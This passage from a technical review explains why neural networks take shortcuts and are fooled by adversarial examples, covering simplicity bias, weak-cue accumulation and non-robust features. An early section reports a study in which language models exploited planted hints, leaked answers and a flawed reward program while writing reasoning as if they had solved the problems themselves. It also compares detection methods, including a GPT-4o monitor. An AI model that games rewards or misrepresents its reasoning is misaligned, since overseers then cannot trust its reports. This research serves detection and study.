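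The earlier experiment does not have this flaw, but it used tiny networks with one middle step. The timing of the changes also varied between training runs. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work, though developers now commonly use it to train reasoning models.

### Removing a hint

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for shortcuts in language models with three to four billion adjustable weights, small by current standards but able to write ordinary prose. They created three opportunities to cheat on problems in mathematics and computer code:

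- The prompt stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was always the correct one.
- The training data leaked the answer without saying so. In mathematics, for example, the number of each question was also its answer.
- The program that rewarded the model during training had a flaw. In mathematics, it accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one.

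The team counts a response as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. For the flawed reward program, an answer is a shortcut if the flawed program accepts it and a sound one rejects it. This definition is useful because it doesn't depend on how convincing the written reasoning looks. Models trained on leaked answers earned higher rewards than models trained without them, but they failed when the leak was missing or pointed to a wrong answer.

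The definition has two weaknesses. First, a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. If a model ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time, it will be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of paired runs (0.5 × 0.5), so chance can look like a shortcut in a single comparison. Second, removing the hint shows that the model needed it, but not that the model used nothing else. The model might partly solve a problem and then rely on the professor's opinion to choose an answer.

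Running every problem twice is also impractical if nobody knows what the hint might be. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of cheating within a single response. They interrupted the model after each step of its reasoning, made it begin its final answer at once, and measured how far its predictions had already settled. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the i-th possible next piece of text, the measure is

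C = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain and more negative the less sure it is. With four possible continuations, equal probabilities of 0.25 give C = −1.39, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give C = −0.17. The team then combined the values from all the steps into one score, which is high when the model settles early.

Shortcut responses did tend to settle early, as if the model had its answer before it began to reason. The table shows how well the score separated shortcut responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the three models.

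| Opportunity to cheat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 0.78–0.83 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Leaked answer | 0.86–0.94 | 0.69–0.77 |
| Flawed reward program | 0.90–0.95 | 0.70–0.77 |

Separation was weaker for code, perhaps because the answers are longer and the first piece of text reveals less about the answer. Early commitment also doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. A model that immediately knows the answer to an easy question will settle early without cheating, as a person does when asked for 7 × 8.

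Reading the models' written reasoning detected shortcuts less well than measuring early commitment. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for signs of cheating in the text, and scored both methods on a scale that combines missed shortcuts with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.59 to 0.66 in mathematics and 0.22 to 0.63 in code, while early commitment scored 0.73 to 0.95 and 0.63 to 0.80. The comparison somewhat favoured early commitment, because the team had tuned its cut-off on similar examples and because GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model might catch more. Asking the models how confident they were didn't work well either, since in most settings they reported less confidence in their shortcut answers than in their honest ones.

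The early-commitment test has no direct human version, because it depends on reading probabilities in the middle of a response. But people also follow hints. The London judges, for example, seemed to rely on the views of the police and the prosecution instead of the facts of the case. A model that accepts a professor's answer to a problem it cannot solve is not obviously reasoning badly, especially in a test where the professor is always right. The fault is that the model writes its steps as if it had worked out the answer itself.

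### Believable conclusions

People also take a well-documented shortcut in logic, judging an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whether or not anyone believes them. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals; some animals bark; so some dogs bark" is invalid, because the animals that bark might all be seals. Many people call the first argument invalid and the second valid.

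Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and language models the same kinds of logical problem. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The models tested date from before 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is a shortcut. It gives the right verdict on most arguments that people meet, because sound reasoning from true premises leads to true conclusions, and it fails on tests that include valid arguments with false conclusions or invalid arguments with true ones. Language models and people look alike on arguments with believable conclusions, but the models of 2019 looked quite unlike people on sentence pairs with shared words, where people's errors did not follow the overlap. Whether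 people seem to reason more carefully than language models therefore depends a good deal on which shortcut researchers test.

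## Why does training settle on one cue, and does that make a network easy to fool?

Networks trained in the standard way tend to use the cue with the simplest rule and ignore the others. This tendency, called simplicity bias, provides the best argument for the third claim of the few-cues account, that relying on few cues makes networks easy to fool. If a network uses only one cue, an attacker has to change only that cue. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made this argument precise enough to test.

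### Cues that need one cut or several

The paper's opening example is telling swans from bears. The rule "white means swan" is simple and works for most pictures, but fails on polar bears. A rule based on shape could be right almost every time, but it is more complicated. The paper measures a cue's complexity by counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone.

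They then built artificial data in which this count is known. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, or coordinates, and each coordinate is a cue. In the simplest kind of cue, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at 0 separates them. In a more complex kind, the values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts. The main dataset has one coordinate of the simple kind and 49 of the complex kind. Any one coordinate is enough for 100% accuracy.

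Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about an even simpler dataset. The first coordinate equals the label, which is +1 or −1. The second is 0 when the label is −1 and randomly −1 or +1 when the label is +1, so separating the labels by this coordinate takes two cuts. The remaining coordinates are noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer that start from small random weights and learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After a small number of steps, such a network almost certainly classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on the first coordinate are far larger than those on the second. The ratio between them grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of coordinates.

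The weights on the second coordinate barely move from their starting values. By the time the network has learned the first cue, its training error is almost zero, and the remaining error does little to make it learn the second. According to the paper, a network with a large margin would have given the two cues equal weight.

### Scrambling a cue to see whether the network uses it

To find out which cues a trained network relies on, the team scrambles a cue by replacing its coordinate in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. The new value is still typical of the data but is unrelated to the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network needed that cue, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network did not use it.

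Scrambling the simple cue reduced networks of several designs to guessing, while scrambling all the complex cues at once had no effect on their accuracy and left their raw scores essentially the same. The unchanged scores are stronger evidence that the networks ignored the complex cues than a cue-conflict test would provide, because in that test a cue that doesn't determine the answer may still have some influence.

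Even with 249 complex cues and only one simple cue, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one. The networks could learn the complex cues, because they reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data when the simple cue was removed.

The team found the same pattern in images. They joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. One class always showed a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, classified these pictures perfectly. When the researchers scrambled the digits, the networks did little better than guessing, but scrambling the vehicles made no difference. The vehicles were a good cue, since one of the four designs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy without digits to rely on.

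Networks can also settle on a simple cue when more accurate ones are available. In another dataset, the simple cue was uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while 49 cues that needed six cuts were perfectly accurate. Networks trained on this data scored about 95% on new examples and used only the simple cue, even after the team had searched 180 combinations of training settings. In the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, networks followed whichever cue predicted the category best, but that cue may also have been easier to learn, and this artificial dataset separates the two properties.

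The starting point affected which cues the network used. When training began with a network that already used the complex cues, the network learned the simple cue too but still relied partly on the complex ones. This could matter for current systems, which developers often adapt from models already trained on large, varied datasets.

### The cost of flipping one cue or twenty-five

Suppose a picture has 50 cues, each equal to +1 for a car and −1 for a truck. If a network uses only the first cue, an attacker can make it call a car a truck by pushing that cue just below 0, a change of about 1. If the network takes a majority vote of all 50, the attacker has to push about 25 cues below 0. Changing 25 cues by 1 each is a total change of √25 = 5 in the L2 norm, five times as large as the change needed to fool the one-cue network. In the L-infinity norm, both changes have size 1, so the extra cues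 give no protection by that measure.

With d cues, an attack must change the input by about √(d/2) to flip the majority vote, which is about 11 for 250 cues. Shah and colleagues make the same argument about their own data. The margin of a classifier that averaged all the cues would grow as √d, whereas the margin of a network that uses only the simplest cue stays the same however many others are available.

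They tested which cues attacks on their networks alter by using universal perturbations, each a single change that an attacker adds to every input. Between 99.3% and 99.9% of the change went to the simplest cue. On the joined pictures, the perturbation altered a few pixels of the digit and left the vehicle alone. Networks of different designs had nearly identical perturbations because they had all learned the same cue. This could explain why a misleading image made for one network often misleads another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found.

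These percentages confirm which cue the networks used, but they don't test whether using more cues would have helped, because an attack on a network with only one cue can only target that cue. The classifier that averages all the cues is theoretical, and the team did not train and attack a network like it.

The calculation also depends on an attacker needing a separate change to weaken each cue. In a photograph, an animal's colour, outline and texture all come from the same pixels, so one change could weaken several cues at once. A majority vote would then give less protection than calculated.

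### Ensembles and adversarial training

Combining networks that each rely on one cue can bring in more cues, but Shah and colleagues found that this depends on whether the cues are equally simple. When every cue needed four cuts, separately trained networks settled on different cues by chance. Each scored about 75% on new examples because the training set was small, and averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When one cue was simpler than the rest but noisy, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten of them left accuracy at 75%.

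Adversarial training did not bring in the other cues when the researchers tested it, although using them would have made the network harder to fool. The data had ten cues that needed four cuts and ten that needed six. A classifier using only the ten simpler cues could have an L2 margin of 0.30, and one using all twenty could have 0.62. With training budgets of up to 0.25, the wider of two networks classified every example correctly under attack using the simpler cues alone. At budgets of 0.30 and above, where it would have needed the others, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. The researchers attribute the failures to the difficulty of optimising the network at large budgets.

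On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from about 0% to between 98% and 99% with an L-infinity budget of 0.30. The team reports that these networks still ignored the vehicles.

If that is right, it counts against the third claim. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks used the same single cue, but an attacker could fool the ordinary ones almost every time and the adversarially trained ones almost never. A 0 and a 1 look very different, so small changes should rarely mislead a network that distinguishes them well. The ordinary networks were therefore fragile both because they relied on the digit alone and because of how they distinguished a 0 from a 1.

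### Large changes that a network does not notice

A network that ignores most cues should also keep its answer when the object in the picture changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An image that exploits it, called an invariance-based example, is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, where the network's answer changes but the true class does not. They attribute both failures to "narrow learning", in which a classifier relies on only a few highly predictive features.

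One study used an invertible network, whose final numbers contain everything needed to reconstruct the input image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as standard ones of the time; its error rate was 29.5%, against 30.4% for ResNet18. The researchers also searched for images with this mismatch in an ordinary ResNet152 and found them, though the effect was only approximate.

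The demonstration is striking but ambiguous. The network gives the new image the same scores as the first picture even though the content is different, so it seems to have ignored the content. But the new image also has much the same content as the second picture and gets different scores, which makes it look like an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the same image can count as either kind of failure, depending on which picture one starts from. The swapped images therefore don't show that ignoring cues causes fragility.

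A second experiment, on handwritten digits, is clearer. The researchers added a single bright pixel to each training image, in a position that revealed the digit. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture. Networks made almost no errors on images like these. The researchers then removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. Guessing among ten digits would give an error rate of 90%.

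| Network | Training | Errors without the pixel | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Standard | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network | Standard | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network | Modified | 34.7% | 60.0% |

Removing one pixel hardly changes the picture, but it made the ResNet wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. Without the pixel, all three networks still did better than chance, so they had learned something about the digits themselves. The bias was less extreme than in the artificial data of Shah and colleagues.

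The modified training penalises the network whenever a second classifier can work out the label from the numbers that the first one ignores. The team introduced it because they blame cross-entropy, the standard measure of error. Cross-entropy rewards a network for extracting enough information to predict the label, but not for accounting for everything else in the image that relates to the label.

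Training a network to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand every change within a size limit were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers. Some changes within the limit alter the true class, and a network trained to ignore every change within the limit will ignore those too.

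### Ignored cues that the network has learned

The scrambling test shows which cues affect a network's output, but a network may detect a cue in its earlier layers and give it no weight in the last one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) make this case in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Retraining the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so if it makes a network stop relying on a shortcut, those layers must already have contained information about a better cue.

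The invertible network gives similar evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the numbers that the original one ignored, and the new classifier did better. An invertible network keeps all the information in an image by design, so keeping it does not by itself show that the network learned anything useful. The new classifier's success is better evidence, because it shows that the ignored numbers were in a form from which another classifier could learn the label.

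In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, the weights on the complex cue stay close to their random starting values, so the network has not learned that cue. The network's outputs look the same in both situations. Developers can adjust the last layer to give more weight to a cue the network has learned, but they have to retrain the earlier layers if the network has not learned the cue.

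The margin argument applies in either case, because an attacker only has to overcome the cues that affect the output. Giving the learned cues more weight might make an attack harder, but could also give the attacker more signals to manipulate. Success against spurious correlations doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### How available a cue is and how well it predicts

The number of cuts is only one reason a cue might be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied both in artificial data with two cues. To make a cue more available, they multiplied its contribution to the input, much like enlarging an object in a photograph or raising its contrast.

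The team compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data, since some reliance on a second cue is often reasonable. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred that cue even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with standard nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

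A similar effect appeared in images. When ResNet-18 learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square by their colours, it relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. When the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Covering parts of the background or removing its colour helped the network classify birds in unusual surroundings.

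Hermann and colleagues derive a formula for which of two cues has more influence on a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let a be the factor that multiplies a cue, and let μ be the distance of each class's average from the midpoint, in standard deviations, before multiplication. If the network uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, it is more sensitive to the cue with the larger a × μ. Suppose one cue has μ = 2, which makes it right 98% of the time, and is not amplified, so a × μ = 2. Another has μ = 1, which makes it right 84% of the time, but is amplified threefold, so a × μ = 3. The network is more sensitive to the second cue, even though it is less reliable. A linear network does not have this bias. The proof relies on several approximations, and it shows the direction of the bias but not that the bias is large.

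This kind of bias doesn't necessarily make a network easier to attack. The product a × μ is also the average distance of a class from the midpoint in the input. An attacker would have to move a typical example by 3 to cancel the amplified cue, which the network relies on, but only by 2 to cancel the better predictor. Using both cues would raise the distance to only √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so ignoring the better predictor reduces it only slightly.

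A background that fills most of a photograph may be similar, since replacing a lake with a forest is a large change. The few-cues argument is therefore strongest when the preferred cue is both simple and easy to alter, like the single bright pixel.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent theories give different reasons why training settles on one cue. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training to compressing a file in two parts. The first part describes the rule, and the second describes whatever the rule fails to predict. The best rule is the one that makes the combined length of the two parts shortest.

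Suppose a simple rule takes 50 bits to write down and leaves one label in ten to chance, while a complex rule takes 500 bits and is always right. Each label left to chance takes one more bit to record. With 1,000 examples, the simple rule needs 50 + 100 = 150 bits in total, so training favors it. With 10,000 examples it needs 1,050 bits, so training favors the complex rule. More data can therefore stop a network from relying on a trivial shortcut. Marty and colleagues add that having little data can also help, by keeping a network from learning a complex but unreliable cue. They report that networks adopted solutions in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark.

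This account explains why a network ignores 249 complex cues when a simple one is already perfect, since including them would only make the description longer. It explains the result with the noisy simple cue less well. Shah and colleagues used 40,000 training examples in that experiment, enough that a perfect rule would seem worth its extra length, but the networks still didn't switch to it. Gradient descent may fail to find the shorter overall description even when one exists.

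Another explanation is how training samples the data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) treats training examples as players that each push the network towards either the shortcut or the cue that defines the task. In their analysis, computing every update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the defining cue. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour before it learned the digit, and smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues. Small batches also do not always prevent shortcut learning, since Shah and colleagues still found it after searching settings that included batches of only four examples.

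The choice of unit may matter too. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that traces the bias to ReLU units, and searches for new units suited to particular tasks. For image classification, the best units were nearly identical to the standard kinds, but in cases of shortcut learning, units that favour more complex functions did better. Shah and colleagues had found the same extreme bias with all four common kinds of unit they tried, so a remedy may need units designed for the purpose.

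Availability is also harder to separate from predictivity in practice than in theory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability with the same kind of mathematics that Hermann and colleagues used for very wide networks. A shortcut's measured availability rose when the shortcut predicted the label more reliably. When a dataset contained several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect one that the network learned later than the others.

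### From artificial data to real images

Shah and colleagues built their datasets so that one cue would be clearly simpler than the rest, whereas real photographs don't come with separate cues ranked by the number of cuts. The researchers write that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain the fragility of real networks, and they call the wider claim a conjecture.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look for a small set of directions in the input that determines the network's output, so they don't have to list the cues. To test a set, they combine two images, taking the part along those directions from the first and everything else from the second. If the network responds as it would to the first image alone, it is ignoring everything outside those directions. They also train a new model on the ignored part to check that it contains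 useful information about the label.

They prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer come to rely on a single direction for a broader class of data than the earlier theorem covered. They also report a similar dependence on a few directions in two real image datasets, one of birds and one drawn from ImageNet. But one direction can be a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, so a network that depends on a few directions could still be combining many weak cues.

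*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tests the link to fragility more directly by varying the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP models and measuring several kinds of robustness. After further training on particular tasks, models that computed more complex functions resisted direct attacks better, as the few-cues account predicts. But models with a stronger simplicity bias did better under distribution shift, which the account would not predict. They were also better at resisting transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares the misleading images on a different model.

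If simplicity bias caused both shortcuts and fragility, reducing it should have helped with both. The result for transfer attacks is also a reason to doubt the apparent gain against direct ones, because an attacker who can inspect a model normally does more damage than one who must work on a substitute. The more complex function may have made harmful changes harder for direct attacks to find without making the changes any less harmful, so the models would seem more robust than they were.

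## Does fragility come instead from adding up many weak cues?

If networks are fragile because they rely on one cue and ignore the others, a network that used every available cue should be hard to fool. The rival explanation is that networks are fragile because they add up a very large number of weak cues, and an attacker can shift all of them slightly at once. In that case, a network that used only a few strong cues would be safer.

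### Small changes that add up

Suppose a classifier is a plain weighted sum of its input values, and an attacker who wants to lower the total may change every value by up to ε. The most damaging change, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. The total then falls by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m,

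where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change is ε however many values there are, but its effect on the total grows in proportion to n.

A weighted sum can be very stable against ordinary noise and still fail against a change chosen to match its weights. For example, a colour picture might have 150,528 values, each given a weight of size 0.01. An attacker could change every value by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and move the sum by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move it by only 0.015.

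Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier that uses a weighted sum of pixels to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the attacked ones. The attack changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

They attacked deep networks in the same way. The attack uses the gradient to find whether raising each input value slightly would increase or decrease the network's error, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it. It fooled one network on 89.4% of handwritten digits, even though it treats the network as a weighted sum near the original picture. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. These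 results fit the weighted-sum calculation, because random noise rarely lines up with the weights.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described this explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves like a single weighted sum along the straight path from a picture to its adversarial version. Networks with ReLU units consist of many linear pieces joined at folds. The path to an adversarial example crossed many of these pieces, significantly more than a path in a random direction. The paper concluded that the assumption is false. Small effects may still add up in such a network, since its error can keep rising as the path crosses successive folds.

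The calculation also relies on an unstated assumption that each pixel carries little evidence compared with the change the attacker is allowed to make to it. If every pixel carried strong evidence, the total for an ordinary picture would grow with n too, and having more pixels would not help the attacker.

### One strong cue and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues modeled this situation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong cue and many weak cues, say 10,000. The strong cue equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each weak cue varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1.

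A single weak cue is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 but leaves the typical value at 0.03, which is three standard deviations on the correct side of 0. The average therefore has the correct sign 99.9% of the time, making it more reliable than the strong cue.

An attacker who may change each value by up to 0.06 can shift every weak cue against the label. The average of the weak cues then becomes −0.03 instead of 0.03, so its sign is nearly always wrong. The same attacker can lower the strong cue from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign. The table shows how accurate each classifier remains as the attacker is allowed larger changes.

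| Largest change to each value | Average of the weak cues | Strong cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

Combining the cues in a better way cannot avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a share δ of ordinary examples wrong, its accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.06 is at most 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

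To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak cues against the strong one. The attack takes an example whose strong cue is right and makes it look exactly like an ordinary example of the other class whose strong cue is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. The factor is 19 because the strong cue is right 19 times as often as it is wrong.

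The training method determines which cues the classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak cues are slightly stronger (averaging 0.04 instead of 0.03), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered examples and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% on both, because the classifier learns to rely on the strong cue. Simplicity bias would not prevent ordinary training from using the weak cues, because each needs only a single cut.

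The researchers found a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. They also made a classifier robust without adversarial training by giving it only the pixels most closely related to the label. As they added more weakly related pixels, its ordinary accuracy rose and its robustness fell. This is direct evidence that using more cues can make a classifier easier to fool, although it comes from linear classifiers on a very simple task.

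### Why the two margin examples disagree

The calculation based on the work of Shah and colleagues gave the opposite result. With 50 cues of equal strength, fooling a majority vote took a perturbation five times as large, in L2 norm, as fooling a classifier that used one cue. The two examples differ in the strength of the cues and in how they measure the attacker's budget.

The table gives the typical margin of three classifiers. For the 50 equal cues, it uses a plain sum rather than the majority vote. The sum is slightly harder to fool because the attacker has to cancel all the evidence, not just reverse half of the votes.

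| Classifier | Margin in L-infinity | Margin in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| One cue of strength 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of 50 cues of strength 1 | 1 | 7.1 |
| Average of 10,000 cues of strength 0.03 | 0.03 | 3 |

For weighted sums in which the attacker can change each cue separately, each column follows a simple rule. In L-infinity, the margin is the weighted average of the cues' strengths. Adding a cue weaker than the current average lowers the margin, and adding one equal to the average leaves it unchanged. In L2, if each weight is proportional to its cue's strength, the margin is the square root of the sum of the squared strengths, so every extra cue raises it, however weak.

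In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, using many cues is therefore also more robust if the attacker's budget is in L2. The average of the weak cues has a typical L2 margin of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, three times that of the strong cue. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.5 could always reverse the strong cue, but the average would still be right 93% of the time. Shifting all 10,000 values by 0.06 changes each one only slightly, but the whole shift has an L2 length of 6.

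Whether extra cues protect a classifier depends on how strong they are compared with the attacker's budget, and on whether that budget limits the change to each value (L-infinity) or the total length of the change. Weak cues do the most harm under an L-infinity budget, which suits an attack that spreads a faint pattern over a whole picture. Neither budget's rule applies exactly to real photographs, where cues share pixels.

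### Distinct cues merged into one average

Both examples assume that every input contains every cue. Photographs often contain only some of them. A picture may show a cat or a frog, but it seldom shows every kind of animal at once. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study a case like this and prove that ordinary training can merge distinct cues in a way that makes a network fragile even in L2.

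In their data, each example belongs to one of k clusters, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres lie at right angles to one another, each √d from the origin, where d is the number of input values. Each example is a cluster centre plus random noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns only the class, not the cluster.

Suppose there are 10,000 input values and ten clusters, five of them kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle. Without the noise, a picture of a cat has a reading of 100 in the cat direction and 0 in the other nine. The paper proves that gradient descent gives every animal unit nearly equal weight on all five animal directions, and does the same for vehicles, so the network in effect compares the total animal reading with the total vehicle reading. A network could instead have a separate detector for each kind of object.

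For the cat, those totals are 100 and 0. An attacker can make both totals 50 by lowering all five animal readings by 10 and raising all five vehicle readings by 10. Any further change in the same direction then changes the answer. The L2 size of this attack is 10 × √10, or about 32.

The same attack on a network with separate detectors would leave readings of 90 for the cat and 10 for each vehicle, so the network would still be right if it chose the highest reading. To fool it, the attacker would have to lower the cat reading by 50 and raise one vehicle reading by 50, a change of about 71. In general, the merged network fails at changes of around √(d/k), although there is a network that could withstand changes of around √d. The gap widens as the number of clusters grows.

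Each cue here identifies its own kind of object very well, so weak cues don't explain the network's fragility. When 50 equal cues are present in every picture, each adds evidence for the right answer, whereas in the picture of a cat, the other four animal directions add none. The network still gives those directions weight, and the attacker can use them. The trained network also follows a simple rule, because comparing the two totals amounts to a single straight cut. A preference for simple rules can therefore lead a network to combine many cues as well as to ignore all but one.

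The team also proves that more detailed labels can solve the problem. If the network learns to predict the cluster and then converts that prediction into a class, gradient descent produces separate detectors and a margin close to the best possible. The labels alone do not guarantee this, since the researchers also construct a fragile network that fits them.

They then tested the idea on real images by dividing the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. When sorting pictures into the two groups, a ResNet18 trained on all ten labels resisted attacks better than one trained only on the group labels. The same happened when networks sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. This fits the theory, but ten labels also give a network more information about each picture, which might help for other reasons. The proof requires far more input values than clusters, very small starting weights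 and a fixed output layer. The team conjectures that a more complicated kind of averaging occurs in real networks.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

These models show that adding up cues can make a classifier fragile, but not that image networks rely on fragile cues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for evidence in photographs. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

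average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average is still positive after the worst change within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong cue's usefulness falls from 0.90 to 0.84 when an attacker may change each value by 0.06, so it is robust. The same attack lowers a weak cue's usefulness from 0.03 to −0.03, so a weak cue is useful but not robust.

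Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick a target class at random, such as "cat".
3. Alter the picture slightly, until the network calls it a cat.
4. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
5. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on nothing but these pictures.
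6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network learned to tell cats from dogs from a training set whose labels look random to a person. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where guessing would give about 10% and 11%, respectively.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
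| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is a control for robust feature leakage, the possibility that the small alteration makes a dog look very slightly like a cat in ways that people could also see. A follow-up by Goh found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from this leakage. In the control, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that learned from the visible dog would then call ordinary dogs cats. The networks still did much better than guessing, so they must have learned from something other than the visible animal.

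The alterations must contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures, because the new network scores well on photographs that neither network has seen. This holds even if the new network is learning how the first one classifies pictures. It could be, since the first network determined every alteration, much as ResNet18 determined the pixels from which other networks learned so easily.

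This could also explain why the same adversarial example often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make altered pictures, then trained five other network designs on them. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by attacks made on the ResNet-50. This result is consistent with the explanation, although five designs is a small sample.

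The experiment doesn't show how many non-robust features a network uses. Under the definition, any function of the input counts as one feature, so the average of 10,000 weak cues is a single non-robust feature with a usefulness of 0.95. A feature can also be fragile without combining many cues. Suppose one cue takes values around ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, so it is right 84% of the time. Another takes values around ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so it is right almost every time. The most accurate classifier gives the second cue 250 times as much weight as the first, and an L2 change of just over 0.1 can fool it.

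Ilyas and colleagues prove in general that a classifier of such data is vulnerable when a change that is small by the attacker's measure is large compared with how much the data normally vary in that direction. The relabelling experiment thus supports the claim that networks use cues too faint to survive an attack, but it only indirectly supports the stronger claim that they add up a great many such cues.

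Some attacks may work without non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't use such features "adversarial bugs".

### The same test on medical images

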